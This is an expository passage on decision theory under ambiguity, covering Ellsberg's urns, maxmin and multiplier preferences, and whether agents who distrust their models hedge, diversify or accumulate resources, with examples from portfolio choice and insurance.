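# Robust control and ambiguity aversion: do agents that distrust their models hedge or accumulate resources?

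## Agents that distrust their own models, and the two rules that describe them

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds when the prizes are the same. Robust control, which economists borrowed from engineering, is a method for choosing a policy when the model behind it may be wrong. The decision-maker starts with one model, treats it as an approximation, and picks the policy that does best under the most harmful model near it. Both ideas concern agents that do not fully trust any single set of probabilities. These agents judge a plan by its worst result across many models, whereas an ordinary decision-maker judges it by its average result under one. Economists use both ideas to study investors, households and central banks.

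The rules these agents follow are better settled than the behaviour that results. The agents may hedge, combining positions so that the outcome depends less on which model is true. They may also accumulate resources, on the thought that resources help under almost any model. An agent could do both, or neither. Fairly small details of the rule determine which behaviour follows mathematically.

### Known odds and unknown odds

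Economists speak of risk when an agent knows the probabilities, or is at least willing to state them, and of ambiguity when it cannot settle on one set of probabilities. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921. A bet on a roulette wheel involves risk, while a bet on whether a new currency will survive for ten years involves ambiguity, because two well-informed people may give very different probabilities and neither can prove the other wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, the economists behind the robust-control rule described below, make a finer distinction in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*. They use "ambiguity" for not knowing how much weight each of several models deserves, and "misspecification" for the unknown ways in which a model may give flawed probabilities. Much of the older literature uses "ambiguity" for both.

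Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, made the distinction testable by experiment. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is either red or black. The known urn holds 50 of each colour, while the unknown urn holds them in an undisclosed proportion. A bet pays 100 dollars if the player correctly names the colour of the ball drawn. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, notes that most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but strictly prefer betting on red from the known urn to betting on red from the unknown one.

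No single probability can produce that pattern. Let $q$ be the player's probability of red in the unknown urn. The player is indifferent between the colours, so $q = 1-q$, which gives $q = 1/2$. The bet on the unknown urn then has the same expected utility as the bet on the known urn, and someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either. Ellsberg claimed that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately, even though it breaks the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage had derived expected utility. Later experimenters found the same pattern with real subjects, beginning with Becker and Brownson in 1964, according to *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010). *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024) surveys the large experimental and theoretical literature that grew out of Ellsberg's article.

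Now suppose the player knows that the share of red balls in the unknown urn is between 0.3 and 0.7, and that utility is just money. The worst case for a bet on red is an urn with 30 red balls, where the bet is worth $0.3 \times 100 = 30$ on average. The worst case for a bet on black is an urn with 70 red balls, where the bet is also worth 30. A bet on the known urn is worth 50. A player who judges each bet by its worst expected value will therefore pay up to 50 for a bet on the known urn but only 30 for a bet on the unknown one, whatever the colour.

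The worst-case model in this calculation changes with the bet. Someone betting on red fears an urn short of red balls, and the same person betting on black fears one short of black balls. Because the worst-case model depends on the bet as well as the urn, it cannot be the player's belief about the urn. The answer also depends heavily on the range allowed for red's share. If that share could be anything from 0 to 1, the worst expected value of either bet is zero, and the player would pay nothing for it.

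### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, gave this way of choosing its standard form in 1989. An act $f$ assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, $u$ is a utility function, and $C$ is a closed and convex set of probability distributions over the states. The agent ranks acts by

$$J(f) = \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP .$$

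The agent computes each act's expected utility under every distribution in $C$, keeps the lowest figure, and compares acts by that figure. For the urn, $C$ contains every distribution that gives red a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. If $C$ has only one member, the formula is ordinary expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler listed conditions on an agent's choices and proved that an agent meets them exactly when the formula, with some $u$ and some $C$, reproduces everything it chooses. Most of the conditions are standard: the agent can compare any two acts, its rankings are transitive and continuous, and it never prefers an act that does worse in every state. The main departure is a weaker version of the classical independence axiom, under which mixing two acts with the same third act never reverses their order. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third act is constant, meaning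 that it pays the same in every state. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. Unless the agent is indifferent between all acts, $C$ is unique, so an observer could in principle recover it from enough choices. The theorem does not establish whether the agent represents such a set internally.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* offers one way to think about why an agent would take the minimum, when a set of distributions could support many other rules. It builds two standards of choice on the same set. By the stricter standard, $f$ beats $g$ only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. This leaves many pairs unranked. For example, a bet on the unknown urn is better than a bet on the known one if the red share is 0.6 and worse if it is 0.4, so the stricter standard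 does not rank them. The looser standard compares the minimum expected utilities, which ranks every pair, and here it favors the known urn. On this reading, the minimum is a rule for agents who must choose even though the distributions disagree, since doing nothing is itself one of the options.

### Hansen and Sargent's constraint and multiplier versions

The maxmin formula is silent about where $C$ comes from. Hansen and Sargent fill the gap with a baseline model, the one model that the agent uses as its best approximation while fearing that it is wrong. The feared models are those close to the baseline, and closeness needs a measure. They use relative entropy. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, one of a series of free lectures on quantitative economics, defines it for a finite list of states with baseline probabilities $\pi_i$ and alternative probabilities $\hat\pi_i$:

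$$\mathrm{ent}(\pi,\hat\pi) = \sum_i \hat\pi_i \log\frac{\hat\pi_i}{\pi_i} .$$

Relative entropy is the average log likelihood ratio between the two models, assuming the alternative is true. It is zero when the models agree and grows as they diverge. Swapping the models changes the figure, so it is not a distance in the geometric sense. If the baseline gives an event a 1% chance and the alternative gives it 90%, relative entropy is about 3.8, but with the roles reversed it is about 2.2. It is infinite whenever the alternative gives some probability to a state that the baseline rules out. An agent that uses this measure can therefore fear that its baseline's odds are badly wrong, but not that an event the baseline treats as impossible will happen.

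In the constraint version, the agent considers every model within a fixed relative entropy $\eta$ of the baseline and evaluates a plan $c$ by

$$\min_{\hat\pi} \sum_i \hat\pi_i\, u(c_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{ent}(\pi,\hat\pi) \le \eta .$$

As Strzalecki points out, this is maxmin expected utility with a particular choice of $C$, namely a ball around the baseline. The multiplier version has no boundary. It admits every model and adds a penalty for distance:

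$$\min_{\hat\pi} \Big[ \sum_i \hat\pi_i\, u(c_i) + \theta\, \mathrm{ent}(\pi,\hat\pi) \Big] .$$

This formula is usually explained as a game against an imaginary opponent called Nature. The agent picks a plan, and Nature then picks probabilities to hurt the agent, subject to a penalty that rises with their distance from the baseline. The robustness parameter $\theta$ is the penalty per unit of distance. When $\theta$ is small, large distortions carry little penalty, so the agent has a lot to fear. As $\theta$ goes to infinity, Nature stops distorting the probabilities, and the agent maximizes expected utility with full trust in its baseline. Some authors write the same parameter as $\sigma = -1/\theta$. Applied work mostly uses the multiplier version because the algebra is easier.

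How much easier becomes clear from solving for the worst-case model. Minimise the bracket over the $\hat\pi_i$, with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to make them add up to one. The first-order condition for each state is

$$u(c_i) + \theta \log\frac{\hat\pi_i}{\pi_i} + \theta - \lambda = 0 ,$$

so the ratio $\hat\pi_i/\pi_i$ must be proportional to $\exp(-u(c_i)/\theta)$. Rescaling gives

$$\hat\pi_i = \frac{\pi_i\, e^{-u(c_i)/\theta}}{\sum_j \pi_j\, e^{-u(c_j)/\theta}} .$$

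Each outcome keeps its baseline probability times an exponential weight, and the weight is larger the worse the outcome. Putting these probabilities back into the bracket leaves a compact expression for the value of the plan:

$$-\theta \log \sum_j \pi_j\, e^{-u(c_j)/\theta} .$$

Suppose a plan has utility 0 in one state and 10 in the other, and the baseline model gives the two states equal probability. At $\theta = 20$ the bad outcome has weight $e^0 = 1$ and the good outcome has weight $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, so the bad outcome's probability rises from one half to $1/1.61 \approx 0.62$. Expected utility under this tilted model is about 3.8, and the penalty adds 0.6, which makes the value 4.4. At $\theta = 5$ the good outcome's weight is $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, and the bad outcome's probability rises to 0.88.

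| $\theta$ | Worst-case probability of the bad outcome | Expected utility under the worst-case model | Penalty | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | above 0.99 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The constraint version tilts the probabilities by the same exponential formula, with the Lagrange multiplier on the entropy limit in place of $\theta$. For any one plan, the two versions can therefore agree exactly on the worst-case model, but they diverge when the plan changes. In the example, a limit of $\eta \approx 0.03$ also puts the bad outcome at 0.62. If the stakes double, so that the utilities are 0 and 20, the constraint agent's worst-case probability stays at 0.62 and its value for the plan doubles exactly, from 3.78 to 7.55. For the multiplier agent with $\theta = 20$, the worst-case probability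 rises to 0.73 and the value goes from 4.38 to 7.60, well short of double. This difference matters for how large a position an agent will take, because a multiplier agent becomes more pessimistic as the stakes rise, whereas a constraint agent fixes in advance how wrong its baseline may be.

For decisions that unfold over time, QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* starts from a baseline law of motion in which next period's state depends on today's state and a random shock, $z_{t+1} = f(z_t, \epsilon_{t+1})$. The models the agent fears add a term to the shock, $z_{t+1} = f(z_t, \epsilon_{t+1} + w_{t+1})$, and Nature chooses $w_{t+1}$ subject to a penalty proportional to $\theta$ times its square. Since $w_{t+1}$ may depend on the whole history, the error can be persistent and well timed, which makes it much more harmful than extra noise. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*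 (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) relates several such games to one another and to the maxmin theory of Gilboa and Schmeidler.

### Distrust or just more risk aversion?

There is an awkward fact about the multiplier formula: an agent with no doubts at all could use it. Engineers had already studied the expression $-\theta \log \sum_j \pi_j e^{-u(c_j)/\theta}$ under the name of risk-sensitive preferences, where the agent trusts its one model completely and simply dislikes variable utility more than an expected-utility agent would. When utility has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, the expression reduces to $\mu - v/(2\theta)$, a plain charge for variance. (It is a decent approximation in the two-state example too, at least for mild fear: the mean is 5 and the variance 25, which at $\theta = 20$ gives 4.375 against the exact 4.381.)

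So an observer who sees only an agent's bets on the unknown urn cannot tell distrust from strong risk aversion, but one who also sees its bets on the known urn can. Strzalecki shows that a multiplier agent evaluates lotteries with known odds by its ordinary utility $u$, and acts with unknown odds by the more concave function $-\exp(-u/\theta)$. With utilities of 0 and 10 and $\theta = 20$, a bet on the known urn is worth 5 and the same bet on the unknown urn is worth 4.4. The gap is due to ambiguity aversion, and Strzalecki proposes to measure $\theta$ from it by asking people what sure sum they would accept in place of each bet. Outside the laboratory there is rarely a known urn to compare with. A household that saves a lot, or an investor who holds few shares, may distrust its model or may only be very risk-averse, and its behaviour in one market is often consistent with both explanations.

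Strzalecki also places the rules in one family, the variational preferences that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini had proposed. These rank an act by the minimum, over all distributions $p$, of its expected utility plus a penalty $c(p)$. A penalty of zero inside $C$ and infinity outside it gives maxmin expected utility, while a penalty of $\theta$ times relative entropy gives the multiplier version. Savage's sure-thing principle singles out the multiplier version within the family. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcomes on some event, those outcomes do not affect which act the agent prefers.

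### Why anyone would reason like this

A perfect Bayesian agent would not need either rule. It would list every model that might be true, give each a prior probability, and average over them. If one of the models were dangerous, the average would already count that danger in proportion to the model's probability.

The case for worst-case rules is that no actual decision-maker can do this. Chamberlain (2020), in a review of the field, stresses that it is hard to specify even one predictive distribution precisely. He quotes Frank Ramsey, a founder of the theory of subjective probability, who compared working out the full logic of his own theory to calculating seven decimal places of a result valid to two. In *Robust Decision Theory and Econometrics*, Chamberlain (2019) describes an investor who doubts a model of returns and can either pay to refine it or adopt a decision rule that is less sensitive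 to its faults. Similarly, Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, aim to acknowledge that a model is misspecified while avoiding the flexible estimation that a better approximation would require. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) build economies in which households and policymakers also recognise that their models are approximations.

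In the multiplier version, the agent doesn't have to search an infinite set of models for the worst one. The exponential formula gives it the tilted probabilities from its baseline model and one extra number, so it never has to write down a rival model, let alone average over all of them. This mostly answers the objection that such a search seems like more work than using a single model, which would make this an odd theory of limited agents. The objection has more force for maxmin with an arbitrary set $C$, because somebody has to describe the set. In both versions, the agent is limited only in what it knows about probabilities. The theory still assumes that it has a clear utility for every outcome and can optimise perfectly once the minimisation is done.

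Hansen and Sargent acknowledge that the rule is a compromise. An agent that considers only its best guess ignores bad possibilities that deserve thought, while one that considers only bad outcomes adopts extreme policies that do poorly in ordinary times. The parameter $\theta$ sets the trade-off between these two concerns. Because there are several rival sets of axioms for rational choice, Hansen and Sargent suggest replacing the word "rational" with "prudent".

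### Describing preferences and advising a designer

The axioms and the engineering method lead to similar formulas, but Barlevy points out that they address different questions. Gilboa and Schmeidler, and those who followed them, asked whether a coherent agent could dislike unknown odds and what its choices would look like. Robust control is advice about what someone should do when they can't determine the probabilities.

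His illustration is a puzzle that the mathematician Richard Bellman posed in 1956. A hiker leaves a straight road, walks one mile into a dense forest at a right angle to it, takes a nap, and wakes with no idea which way he came. He could walk a mile in any direction and then follow the circle of radius one mile around the place where he woke, and he would be sure to reach the road within $1 + 2\pi \approx 7.28$ miles. Bellman suggested choosing the path with the shortest worst-case distance, and in 1957 Isbell found that path; the distance is about 6.40 miles. Bellman meant this as a rule for any search of the kind, but the axioms imply much less. If a hiker's preferences over search plans satisfy them, he acts as if he had a set of beliefs about the road and guarded against the worst of them. The axioms don't require the same hiker to use a worst-case rule if the road is two miles away.

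The hiker also has an advantage over most economic agents because his set of possibilities is fixed by the forest, where the road touches a circle of known size. An economist's set of feared models depends on the choice of a baseline and of $\theta$ or $\eta$. Theory does not determine these choices, but economists can limit them by checking which rival models are hard to reject using past data.

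Critics have objected to these rules more as advice than as descriptions of behaviour. Lars Svensson objected that models at the edge of the feared set may be extremely improbable and still determine the policy. Barlevy replies that the rules are meant for cases with no probability distribution over models, and without one nobody can call the worst case improbable. That seems a good defence of the hiker, but a weaker one of an agent with a baseline, who has already said which model is the best guess. Christopher Sims objected that worst-case rules violate the sure-thing principle and so expose the agent to Dutch books, sequences of gambles that it accepts one by one and almost surely loses overall. This applies to maxmin and to the constraint version, but by Strzalecki's theorem the one-period multiplier version satisfies the principle, so an objection to that version needs a different argument.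 Barlevy concludes that without probabilities no criterion is the correct one, and that the appeal of minimising the worst loss is a matter of taste.

The distinction limits what each kind of evidence can show about hedging and accumulation. Experiments in which people avoid the unknown urn support the description but leave open whether a central bank should copy them. A proof that the robust policy keeps a large reserve (a stock of resources, such as cash, that can serve many purposes) identifies the best plan under one criterion and shouldn't be read as a forecast of what worried people do.

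### What "accumulating" can mean

"Cautious agents accumulate safe resources" can mean more than one thing, so people who disagree about it may be making compatible claims.

Accumulating resources can mean moving to a safer mix of assets, though strictly speaking this is not accumulation, because it changes only the form of a fixed stock. For example, an investor who moves from 60 in shares and 40 in cash to 30 in shares and 70 in cash has more cash but the same total. Portfolio theory mostly deals with this case. Epstein and Schneider, reviewing models of ambiguity aversion, argue that the multiple-priors rule gives very different predictions here from ordinary expected utility.

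Fear about future income can lead a household to hold a larger total stock of savings. Suppose that each year a household adds 6 from its income to its savings and spends a tenth of them. Its savings climb towards 60, where the tenth it spends equals the 6 it adds. If fear raises the yearly addition to 8, its savings climb towards 80. The household has given up consumption to own more, so this is accumulation, but its savings eventually level off. In QuantEcon's example, a consumer who distrusts the model of his own income also saves more out of fear. He consumes less now, and by his baseline model he should expect to consume more later.

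Finally, it can mean a stock that grows without limit. If savings earn 5% a year and the owner spends only 3% of them, they grow by 2% a year, and there is no level at which the owner has enough. This is a far stronger claim than the other two, and distrust alone does not obviously imply it. An agent whose worst feared model involves a loss of 50 has a reason to hold 50 against it, but needs another reason to hold 500. Either the feared losses must grow with the stock, or extra resources must be useful for something other than covering the loss.

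## Spreading bets so that no single model can do much harm

The player at the unknown urn can protect himself without accumulating anything. When the share of red balls is between 0.3 and 0.7, a ticket that pays 100 on one colour has an expected payoff of only 30 in the worst case. If he instead holds half a ticket on each colour, one half must win, so he gets 50 whichever ball is drawn. This raises his worst case from 30 to 50 at no extra cost. The strongest reason for calling these agents hedgers is that a preference for this kind of trade is one of the axioms.

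### The mixing axiom

The axiom is David Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, under which the mixture $\tfrac12 f + \tfrac12 g$ of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. An expected-utility agent is always indifferent between the mixture and either act. Saito (2014) motivates the axiom in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* by pointing out that a mixture's payoffs can vary less across states than those of the acts it combines, as with the two half tickets.

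The maxmin formula has this property because

$$\min_{P \in C} E_P\!\left[\tfrac12 u(f) + \tfrac12 u(g)\right] \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)] + \tfrac12 \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(g)] .$$

The left side evaluates both halves of the mixture under the single distribution that is worst for the mixture, while the right side evaluates each half under its own worst distribution. The two sides are equal when the same distribution is worst for both acts, so mixing two tickets on red gains nothing. An agent gains from hedging only to the extent that its positions have different worst-case models.

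Multiplier agents hedge too. With a baseline of one half for each colour and $\theta = 20$, the formula from the previous section gives a value of about 13.7 for a full ticket on red and 50 for the pair of half tickets.

### Raiffa's coin

The statistician Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that the player doesn't need half tickets if he has a fair coin. He bets on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whether the ball is red or black, he then wins with probability one half. He has turned unknown odds into known ones for free, so he has no reason to pay extra for the known urn. Raiffa meant this as a criticism of Ellsberg's choices, but it can also be read as showing how easily an ambiguity-averse player can hedge.

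Saito accepts the arithmetic and questions the order of the steps. Raiffa takes each colour of ball in turn and asks what the coin does. One could also take each side of the coin in turn. After heads the player holds an ordinary bet on red, which is worth 30 to him, and after tails he holds a bet on black, also worth 30. Writing $p$ for the share of red balls, the two calculations are

$$100 \min_p \left[\tfrac12 p + \tfrac12 (1-p)\right] = 50 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 100 \left[\tfrac12 \min_p p + \tfrac12 \min_p (1-p)\right] = 30 .$$

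The first calculation is right if the contents of the urn are fixed before the toss and so cannot depend on it. The second suits an agent who fears that the state will be settled after the toss, possibly to counter its result. The same question of timing matters for randomising against an adversary. For an urn that somebody filled yesterday, the second calculation seems too pessimistic. Saito nevertheless treats the choice between them as a matter of the agent's belief and represents it with a weight $\delta$ between 0 and 1. In this example the coin is worth $50\delta + 30(1-\delta)$.

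Ke and Zhang's *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (2020) allows for intermediate cases, where Nature makes part of its choice before the agent moves and the rest afterwards. Suppose Nature first decides whether the red share is between 0.3 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.7, and fixes the exact share only after the toss. If it chose the lower range, the worst chance of winning is 0.3 after heads and 0.5 after tails, an average of 0.4. The upper range also gives 0.4. The bet is then worth 40, so the coin removes half of the loss from ambiguity.

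Even an agent who agrees with Raiffa about timing must be able to commit to the coin's result for the hedge to work. Once the coin has landed heads, he is holding the bet on red that he disliked, and he would rather toss again. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, note that he could keep tossing and end up betting on the known urn after all.

Their experiment supplied both. The known urn gave a 49% chance of winning. In some treatments, besides betting on the known urn or on either colour of the unknown one, subjects could have a third party toss a coin after the draw to decide which colour of the unknown urn to bet on. This option wins half the time whatever is in the urn, so it beats the known urn under every standard model of ambiguity aversion. Some subjects also watched two short videos that worked through the coin bet, one colour by colour,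 as Raiffa did, and the other by heads and tails.

| | Chose known urn, no coin on offer | Chose known urn, coin on offer | Took the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard description only | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| After both videos | 58% | 23% | 55% |

With only the standard description, about a quarter of subjects took a free hedge, and a larger share picked a strictly worse option. Explanation roughly doubled uptake of the hedge. This is only weak evidence that people want to hedge once they understand how, because each cell has just 54 to 60 subjects and an expected-utility maximiser could also take the coin. The rise from 45% to 58% could easily be chance. Even after both videos, 23% of those offered the coin still bet on the known urn, which no standard model of ambiguity aversion allows.

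Random devices can also hide ambiguity aversion in experiments. Subjects often answer a series of questions and are paid for one chosen at random. A subject who bets on red in one question and on black in another has in effect tossed Raiffa's coin. Baillon and colleagues (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, estimate that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects treated the questions as one problem in this way. Such people can look ambiguity-neutral because the random payment already gives them a hedge.

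### Limit orders in place of coins

Investors rarely toss coins, but market prices are random too. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) shows that investors can use a limit order, an instruction to trade that depends on the price, in place of a coin toss.

In their example, an asset will be worth either $-1$ or $1$, and a risk-neutral trader may buy or sell at most one unit. Suppose the trader thinks the probability that it will be worth $1$ is somewhere between 1/4 and 3/4, so its expected value is between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. If he sees the price first and then applies maxmin, he buys if the price is below $-1/2$, sells if it is above $1/2$, and does nothing in between.

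Now suppose he must give his instructions before he knows the price, and that the price is equally likely to be anywhere from $-1$ to $1$ and carries no information about the asset. An order to buy at any price below 0 and sell at any price above 0 is better in both states than the cautious order, which tells his broker to do exactly what he would have done on seeing the price. It makes extra purchases a quarter of the time, at an average price of $-1/4$, and extra sales a quarter of the time, at an average price of $1/4$. These purchases and sales cancel on average, so the expected gain from them is 1/8 whatever the asset's final value.

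Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version in which the trader may also be unsure how prices relate to final values. Whenever an ambiguity-averse trader would choose a limit order, some expected-utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk would choose it too. This holds for maxmin preferences, multiplier preferences and most other models used in finance. If the trader's doubts are represented by a closed and convex set of distributions, the expected-utility maximiser's belief can come from inside that set, so it need not be extreme.

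So a trader who hedges as well as the theory allows no longer appears to distrust his model. This result depends on him placing the order in advance and not changing it. A maxmin trader who reconsiders after seeing the price may want to cancel, much as the player with the coin wants to toss again.

### Sharing ambiguity with other people

People can also hedge by trading with each other. Suppose one player holds a ticket on red and another holds a ticket on black. Each values his ticket at 30, for a total of 60, although together they are certain to collect 100. If they swap half of each ticket, each player is certain to get 50.

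The same arithmetic works for any fixed total $T$ and any set $C$ that both people share. Let one person hold $x$, which varies with the state, and the other hold $T - x$. If utility is linear, their worst-case values add up to

$$\min_{P \in C} E_P[x] + \min_{P \in C} E_P[T - x] = T - \left(\max_{P \in C} E_P[x] - \min_{P \in C} E_P[x]\right).$$

The bracket is the width of the range of expected values for $x$, which is 40 for the two tickets. It measures the pair's loss from leaving each other exposed, which they can recover by trading until neither person's expected payoff depends on the model. More generally, when the total is unambiguous, every Pareto-optimal allocation is also unambiguous. An allocation is Pareto-optimal if no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

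The total is often uncertain too, as when a drought hits every farm in a region. *Ambiguity Aversion and Incompleteness of Financial Markets* (Mukerji and Tallon, 2001) describes the case where people can trade claims on every state. At a Pareto-optimal allocation, everyone does well and badly in the same states. They therefore share a worst-case model, agree about what assets are worth, and pool their risks much as expected-utility agents would. Ambiguity aversion by itself doesn't stop this trade, since an agent that starts out exposed has to trade to hedge.

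Insurance is an everyday example. An owner who thinks the chance of losing a house worth 100 is between 1% and 5% will, under maxmin, pay up to 5 for full cover, even if his best single guess is 2%. The economist Truman Bewley remarked that Gilboa–Schmeidler (maxmin) agents would be very apt to buy insurance. Unlike them, the agents in his own model of decisions under unknown odds favour the status quo. They leave it only for something better under every distribution they consider, so, as Mukerji and Tallon observe, they may refuse to trade wherever they start.

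### Equal weights

An investor choosing among many assets faces a harder version of the urn problem. Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal (2011) prove in *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity* that as the investor's doubt about the model grows, the best portfolio approaches an equal split among all available assets.

Their investor has a baseline distribution $P$ for the losses on $N$ assets and fears every distribution within a distance $\kappa$ of it. The distance is the Kantorovich (or Wasserstein) metric, which measures how far one would have to move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. The investor picks weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ that add up to one and minimise risk in the worst case. For a standard measure of risk, expected loss plus $\gamma$ times the standard deviation of loss, the worst case works out to

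$$\text{risk under } P \;+\; \kappa \sqrt{1+\gamma^2}\,\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_N^2} .$$

The second term is a penalty for ambiguity that depends only on how concentrated the portfolio is. The last square root is 1 when everything is in one asset and 1/2 when the portfolio is split equally among four. The worst-case model shifts each asset's loss in proportion to the investor's position in it, so the largest positions are hurt most. When $\kappa$ is small, the investor still favors assets that look good under the baseline, but when $\kappa$ is large, the penalty dominates, and equal weights minimize it.

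Pflug and colleagues tried this on weekly returns from 2007 to 2010 for seven indices covering shares, property, US Treasury bonds and gold. When they measured risk by the average loss in the worst outcomes, equal weights became exactly optimal at $\kappa = 0.026$, well below 0.0734, the value at which their theorem guarantees this result. With the risk measure above, the weights came very close to equal but never seemed to become exactly equal.

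Pflug and colleagues also suggest that model doubt might explain why equal weights are so hard to beat in practice. That seems plausible, but an equal-weights portfolio depends on which funds are offered. If a provider splits one share fund into two, an equal-weights investor puts more into shares, although nothing about the economy has changed. Pflug and colleagues cite experiments by Benartzi and Thaler in which people choosing pension funds did much the same, and they don't recommend equal weighting in general.

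Pflug and colleagues warn that their result may not hold if the distance between models is measured by relative entropy, as Hansen and Sargent measure it. An agent that uses relative entropy never fears what its baseline rules out. If the baseline treats the return on cash as certain, all the feared models do too, and growing fear should push the investor towards cash. Under the Kantorovich metric, the feared models can lower the return on cash as easily as the return on shares, so cash is as doubtful as any other asset. *Even allocation strategy under high model ambiguity*, a summary of the result on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same reasoning to doing nothing, which gets only a $1/N$ share if it is as ambiguous as the other options. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, point out that investors can often estimate each asset's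 distribution accurately, in which case a ball that treats everything as equally doubtful includes many models they have no reason to fear.

### Minimising regret

Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, split his own pension contributions equally between bonds and shares. Pflug and colleagues quote his explanation: "My intention was to minimize my future regret." Minimizing regret is a separate decision rule that also produces diversification, but for a different reason.

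The regret of an act under a model is the gap between its result and the best result available under that model. An agent using minimax regret chooses the act with the smallest maximum regret across the models, whereas an agent using maxmin chooses the act with the best worst-case result. The economist Charles Manski has applied minimax regret to a planner who must assign treatments to a population. Suppose the old treatment cures 50 patients in 100, while the new one cures between 30 and 80. The planner gives the new treatment to a fraction $d$ of patients.

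Under maxmin, the worst case is $50 - 20d$ cures per 100 patients, so the planner sets $d = 0$ and gives everybody the old treatment. Under minimax regret, the planner compares the cures lost in each case. If the new treatment cures 80, withholding it from some patients loses $30(1-d)$ cures. If it cures 30, using it loses $20d$. The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at $d = 0.6$, where the regret is 12 cures in either case.

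So the regret rule diversifies here and maxmin doesn't. Maxmin mixes options only when they fail under different models, and the old treatment doesn't fail under any. The regret rule also counts missed gains, which gives the planner a reason to try the uncertain option. An even split like the one in Markowitz's remark could come from following either rule or neither.

### Assets that can all disappoint at once

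Mukerji and Tallon show that the standard argument for diversification, that independent errors average out, can fail when each asset carries its own ambiguity.

Their example is a shopkeeper in Detroit whose income depends on the car industry. No insurer will cover her against a slump, but she could sell car-industry shares short and hold government bonds, so that she gains when the industry does badly. Each firm also has troubles unrelated to the industry. If the odds of these troubles are known, they hardly matter, because across enough firms they average out to a known figure.

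Now suppose each firm's own component is either 0 or 1, and she knows only that its probability of being 1 is between 1/4 and 3/4. The average over a very large number of firms will almost surely lie between 1/4 and 3/4, but she can't narrow that range. Adding firms removes the randomness around the mean but doesn't reduce her uncertainty about the mean itself. A buyer of the portfolio therefore acts as if the average will be 1/4, and a short seller acts as if it will be 3/4.

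This can stop the hedge. Suppose a share pays 1 in a slump or 2 in a boom, plus a firm-specific component of either 0 or 2, and agents know only that each value of this component has a probability of at least 0.2. Even in a boom, a buyer counts on no more than $2 + 0.2 \times 2 = 2.4$. A short seller expects to owe at least $1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.6$, even in a slump. No price suits both, however many firms the portfolio contains, so the shopkeeper keeps her exposure to the car industry. Mukerji and Tallon prove that this happens when the firm-specific component varies more than the industry-wide one and is ambiguous enough.

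Pflug and colleagues get the opposite result because their investor fears a limited total amount of error. Suppose Nature can lower the expected returns of four assets by amounts whose squares add up to at most 16. If the investor puts everything in one asset, Nature can lower his return by 4. If he divides his money equally, the worst Nature can do is lower each return by 2, so he loses only 2. But if Nature can lower all four returns by 4 at once, he loses 4 however he divides his money. Hedging works best in the urn example, because a shortage of red balls is necessarily a surplus of black ones.

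## Staying out: no-trade intervals and portfolio inertia

A single investor can have both of the fears that kept the Detroit shopkeeper from trading, the buyer's and the short seller's. When she considers buying an asset, she fears the models under which it pays little, and when she considers selling it short (selling a borrowed unit and owing its payoff later), she fears those under which it pays a lot. Dow and Werlang (1988), in *Uncertainty aversion and the optimal choice of portfolio*, showed that an ambiguity-averse agent therefore has a range of prices at which it neither buys nor sells short, whereas an expected-utility agent has only one such price. *Econometrica* published the result in 1992, and economists have since used it to explain why so many households own no shares.

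### The interval

Suppose an asset pays 3 in a high state and 1 in a low state. The agent has only cash, its utility is just money, and it thinks the probability $q$ of the high state is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. The asset's expected payoff is $1 + 2q$. A buyer fears $q = 0.3$ and values a unit at 1.6, while a short seller fears $q = 0.6$ and expects to owe 2.2. Let $W$ be the agent's cash, $p$ the price and $x$ the number of units it holds, with a negative $x$ for a short position. A maxmin agent values the position at

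$$V(x) = W + \min_{0.3 \le q \le 0.6} x\,(1 + 2q - p) = \begin{cases} W + x\,(1.6 - p) & \text{if } x \ge 0, \\ W + x\,(2.2 - p) & \text{if } x < 0. \end{cases}$$

At a price of 2, each unit bought lowers this value by 0.4 and each unit sold short lowers it by 0.2, so the agent does best by doing neither. It also does best by staying out at every other price between 1.6 and 2.2. An expected-utility agent with $q = 0.45$ would value a unit at 1.9 whether buying or selling, so it would buy at any price below 1.9 and sell short at any price above 1.9.

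The no-trade interval is 0.6 wide, which is the difference between the two payoffs times the width of the range for $q$. More doubt makes the interval wider. The argument assumes the agent sees the price before deciding. With limit orders, the interval can disappear, as the previous section explained.

### The kink at certainty

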